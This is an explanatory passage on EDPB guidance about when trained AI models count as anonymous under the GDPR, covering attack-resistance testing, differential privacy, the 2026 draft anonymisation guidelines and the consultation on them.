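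The EDPB said that trained models are not always anonymous and told regulators to decide case by case. Regulators should look at how the company chose and filtered its data, whether it used techniques such as differential privacy, and how well the model resisted attacks such as membership inference, model inversion and extraction. A public model may need more testing than one that only employees can use. The EDPB set no maximum ε for differential privacy and no acceptable attack success rate. It warned that passing a test is evidence of resistance only to the attacks in that test, and that output measures may not prevent direct extraction from the model.

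A company that can't document its claim that a model is anonymous may breach the GDPR's accountability rule. If the company can show that it trained a model unlawfully but then made it anonymous, the EDPB considers that the GDPR would not apply to the model's later use, as long as that use involves no personal data.

The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (July 2026) bring the legal test closer to differential privacy. To check whether an inference about someone depends on that person's data, a company can compare the results with and without their records. If the inference works equally well both ways, it comes from knowledge about the population and doesn't count against anonymity. By this reasoning, most of the warfarin attack's success would not count, because the attack worked almost as well on patients outside the training data.

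The draft also treats membership inference itself as a possible breach of anonymity, because learning that someone's record was in a rowing club's data reveals that they belong to the club. An attack on a large dataset can count as a breach even if it succeeds against only one person, provided the attacker can tell which result is correct. Carlini and colleagues make the same distinction when they argue for measuring attacks at very low false positive rates.

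The consultation on the EDPB's draft anonymisation guidelines ran until 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026). A companion draft, the EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), recommends that developers exclude unnecessary personal data before and after collection, which leaves less for a model to memorise. The underlying law may also change, as EU governments agreed on 21 October 2026 on a negotiating position that would make it easier to train AI on personal data, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026).
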